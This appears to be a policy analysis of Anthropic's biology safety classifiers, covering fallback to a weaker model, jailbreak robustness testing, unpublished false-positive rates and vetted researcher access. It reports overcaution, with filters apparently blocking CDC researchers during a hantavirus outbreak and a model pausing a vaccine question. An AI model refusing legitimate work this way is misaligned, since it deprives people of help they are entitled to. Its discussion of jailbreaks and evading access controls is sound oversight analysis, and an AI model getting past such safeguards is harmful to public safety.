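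A fallback is milder than a refusal, since the user usually gets an answer from a fairly capable model. It also reduces what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. An attacker who fails to get past Fable's filter still gets whatever answer Opus gives, so the jailbreak adds only the difference between the two, which may be small for some tasks. On a protein-design test in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards, against 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. If the models were as close on dangerous tasks, restricting only the strongest one would hinder scientists little but add little protection for the public, and most of the protection would have to come from Opus's own safeguards.

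### Public-health researchers and the hantavirus outbreak

The Next Web, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. This is the most troubling report of over-blocking, but the article doesn't say which model the researchers used, how many were affected, or whether the block delayed the outbreak response.

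Fable 5 is unlikely to have caused the cruise ship outbreak. Fortune (2026) was already covering the outbreak on 8 May, a month before Fable's release on 9 June. Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June, after only three or four days. By 24 June the CDC was preparing to end its response, according to a report cited by the medical journal AJMC.

The CDC case more likely involved an earlier model. In a May forum post, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, the user pell wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had paused a chat after a one-line question about how to develop a hantavirus vaccine and offered to continue with the older Sonnet 4. The post is unverified, but it describes the same kind of failure before Fable existed. The CDC case therefore suggests that the filters could obstruct legitimate work even when Anthropic wasn't trying to block nearly all biology.

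During an outbreak, researchers who need an answer that day can't wait for a company to check their credentials, so a public-health agency would need to have its access approved beforehand.

### What the 85% fall measures

In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution used to train its biology classifier to describe permitted uses in more detail. It asked internal and outside experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported that, in testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users can now expect more answers about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

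In September, Anthropic described the result differently, writing that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests "related to elementary biology and medical questions". That is not the same as an 85% fall in all fallbacks. Suppose that out of 1,000 fallbacks at launch, 900 involved elementary or medical questions and 100 involved professional research that remains blocked. An 85% fall in all fallbacks would leave 150. An 85% fall in the elementary and medical ones alone would leave 235, a total reduction of 76.5%. Professional researchers would see no improvement in either case.

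Neither figure is a false-positive rate of the kind GovAI recommends, because Anthropic didn't publish the starting point. An 85% reduction would leave 13.5% of harmless elementary questions blocked if the launch filter had stopped 90% of them, but only 3% if it had stopped 20%.

Fable still passes virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The company's research shows how much these restrictions may hold back legitimate biology. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents work by a combination of Mythos and Opus models, and notes that the company's most capable model blocks life-science research tasks. In later tests of Mythos 5.1, nearly half the proteins it designed to attach to 12 chosen targets worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15%. Those are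 Anthropic's figures for a product it wants to promote, though outside organisations did the laboratory tests.

### Did robustness hold?

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no numbers with that statement. The August post doesn't report what share of harmful requests the old and new versions blocked, how long red teamers attacked the new one, or whether anyone outside the company tried.

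The September announcement leaves the same gap. For cyber, Anthropic describes its own attacks on Fable 5.1's safeguards, tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the company Gray Swan, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Its biology summary covers only what the model can do, based on expert red teaming, automated tests and an exercise with PhD-level biologists. Anthropic says the more precise biology filters still provide robust protection, but gives no result to support this.

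FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 when it tested the model in late June and July. The model still had the broad launch filter then, which would have stopped most biological requests whether or not it could recognise an attack, so the result doesn't show that the filter could recognise attacks.

A filter can be narrowed without being weakened. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, teaching a classifier about permitted subjects made it more robust. The August rewrite did something similar, so it may have improved both precision and robustness. But it also reduced Fable's safety margin, and a hazardous request presented as a clinical question may now get through more easily.

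Running the same attacks against both versions would settle most of this. FAR.AI already has 1,500 combinations that it tried on the old filter, and Anthropic's bounty hunters could add adaptive attacks. Anthropic could then publish the results without revealing a working method. They would include the share of harmful requests each version blocked, the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, how accurate the model remained once jailbroken, and the fall in false positives.

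### Access for vetted researchers

Anthropic vets professional biologists instead of loosening the filter for everyone. In 2025 it exempted some users from its classifiers after its staff manually reviewed their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. The new Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research, while the model's other protections stay in place.

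Anthropic developed the access with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September, when only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. With Mythos 5.2, life-science researchers can apply. A university laboratory abroad may still be at a disadvantage to a large American company. The public pages don't give the number of applicants, the rejection rate or the waiting time, which would show how much of the burden on legitimate biology the programme removes.

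GovAI's proposal pairs such access with extra oversight, and Anthropic's September threat report supports that condition. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of biological misuse between December and August. In two of them, researchers sought help with gain-of-function work, which makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls", not that an attack was imminent. It concluded that protecting such content requires checking accounts and institutions and storing enough data to identify misuse.

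Privacy and oversight conflict over stored data. Using Mythos models requires 30 days of data retention by default. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. A pharmaceutical company has good reason to want this, since its questions could reveal an unannounced drug. But if a state-backed laboratory passed the vetting, it could get the restricted answers without a jailbreak, and its own staff would review the alerts.
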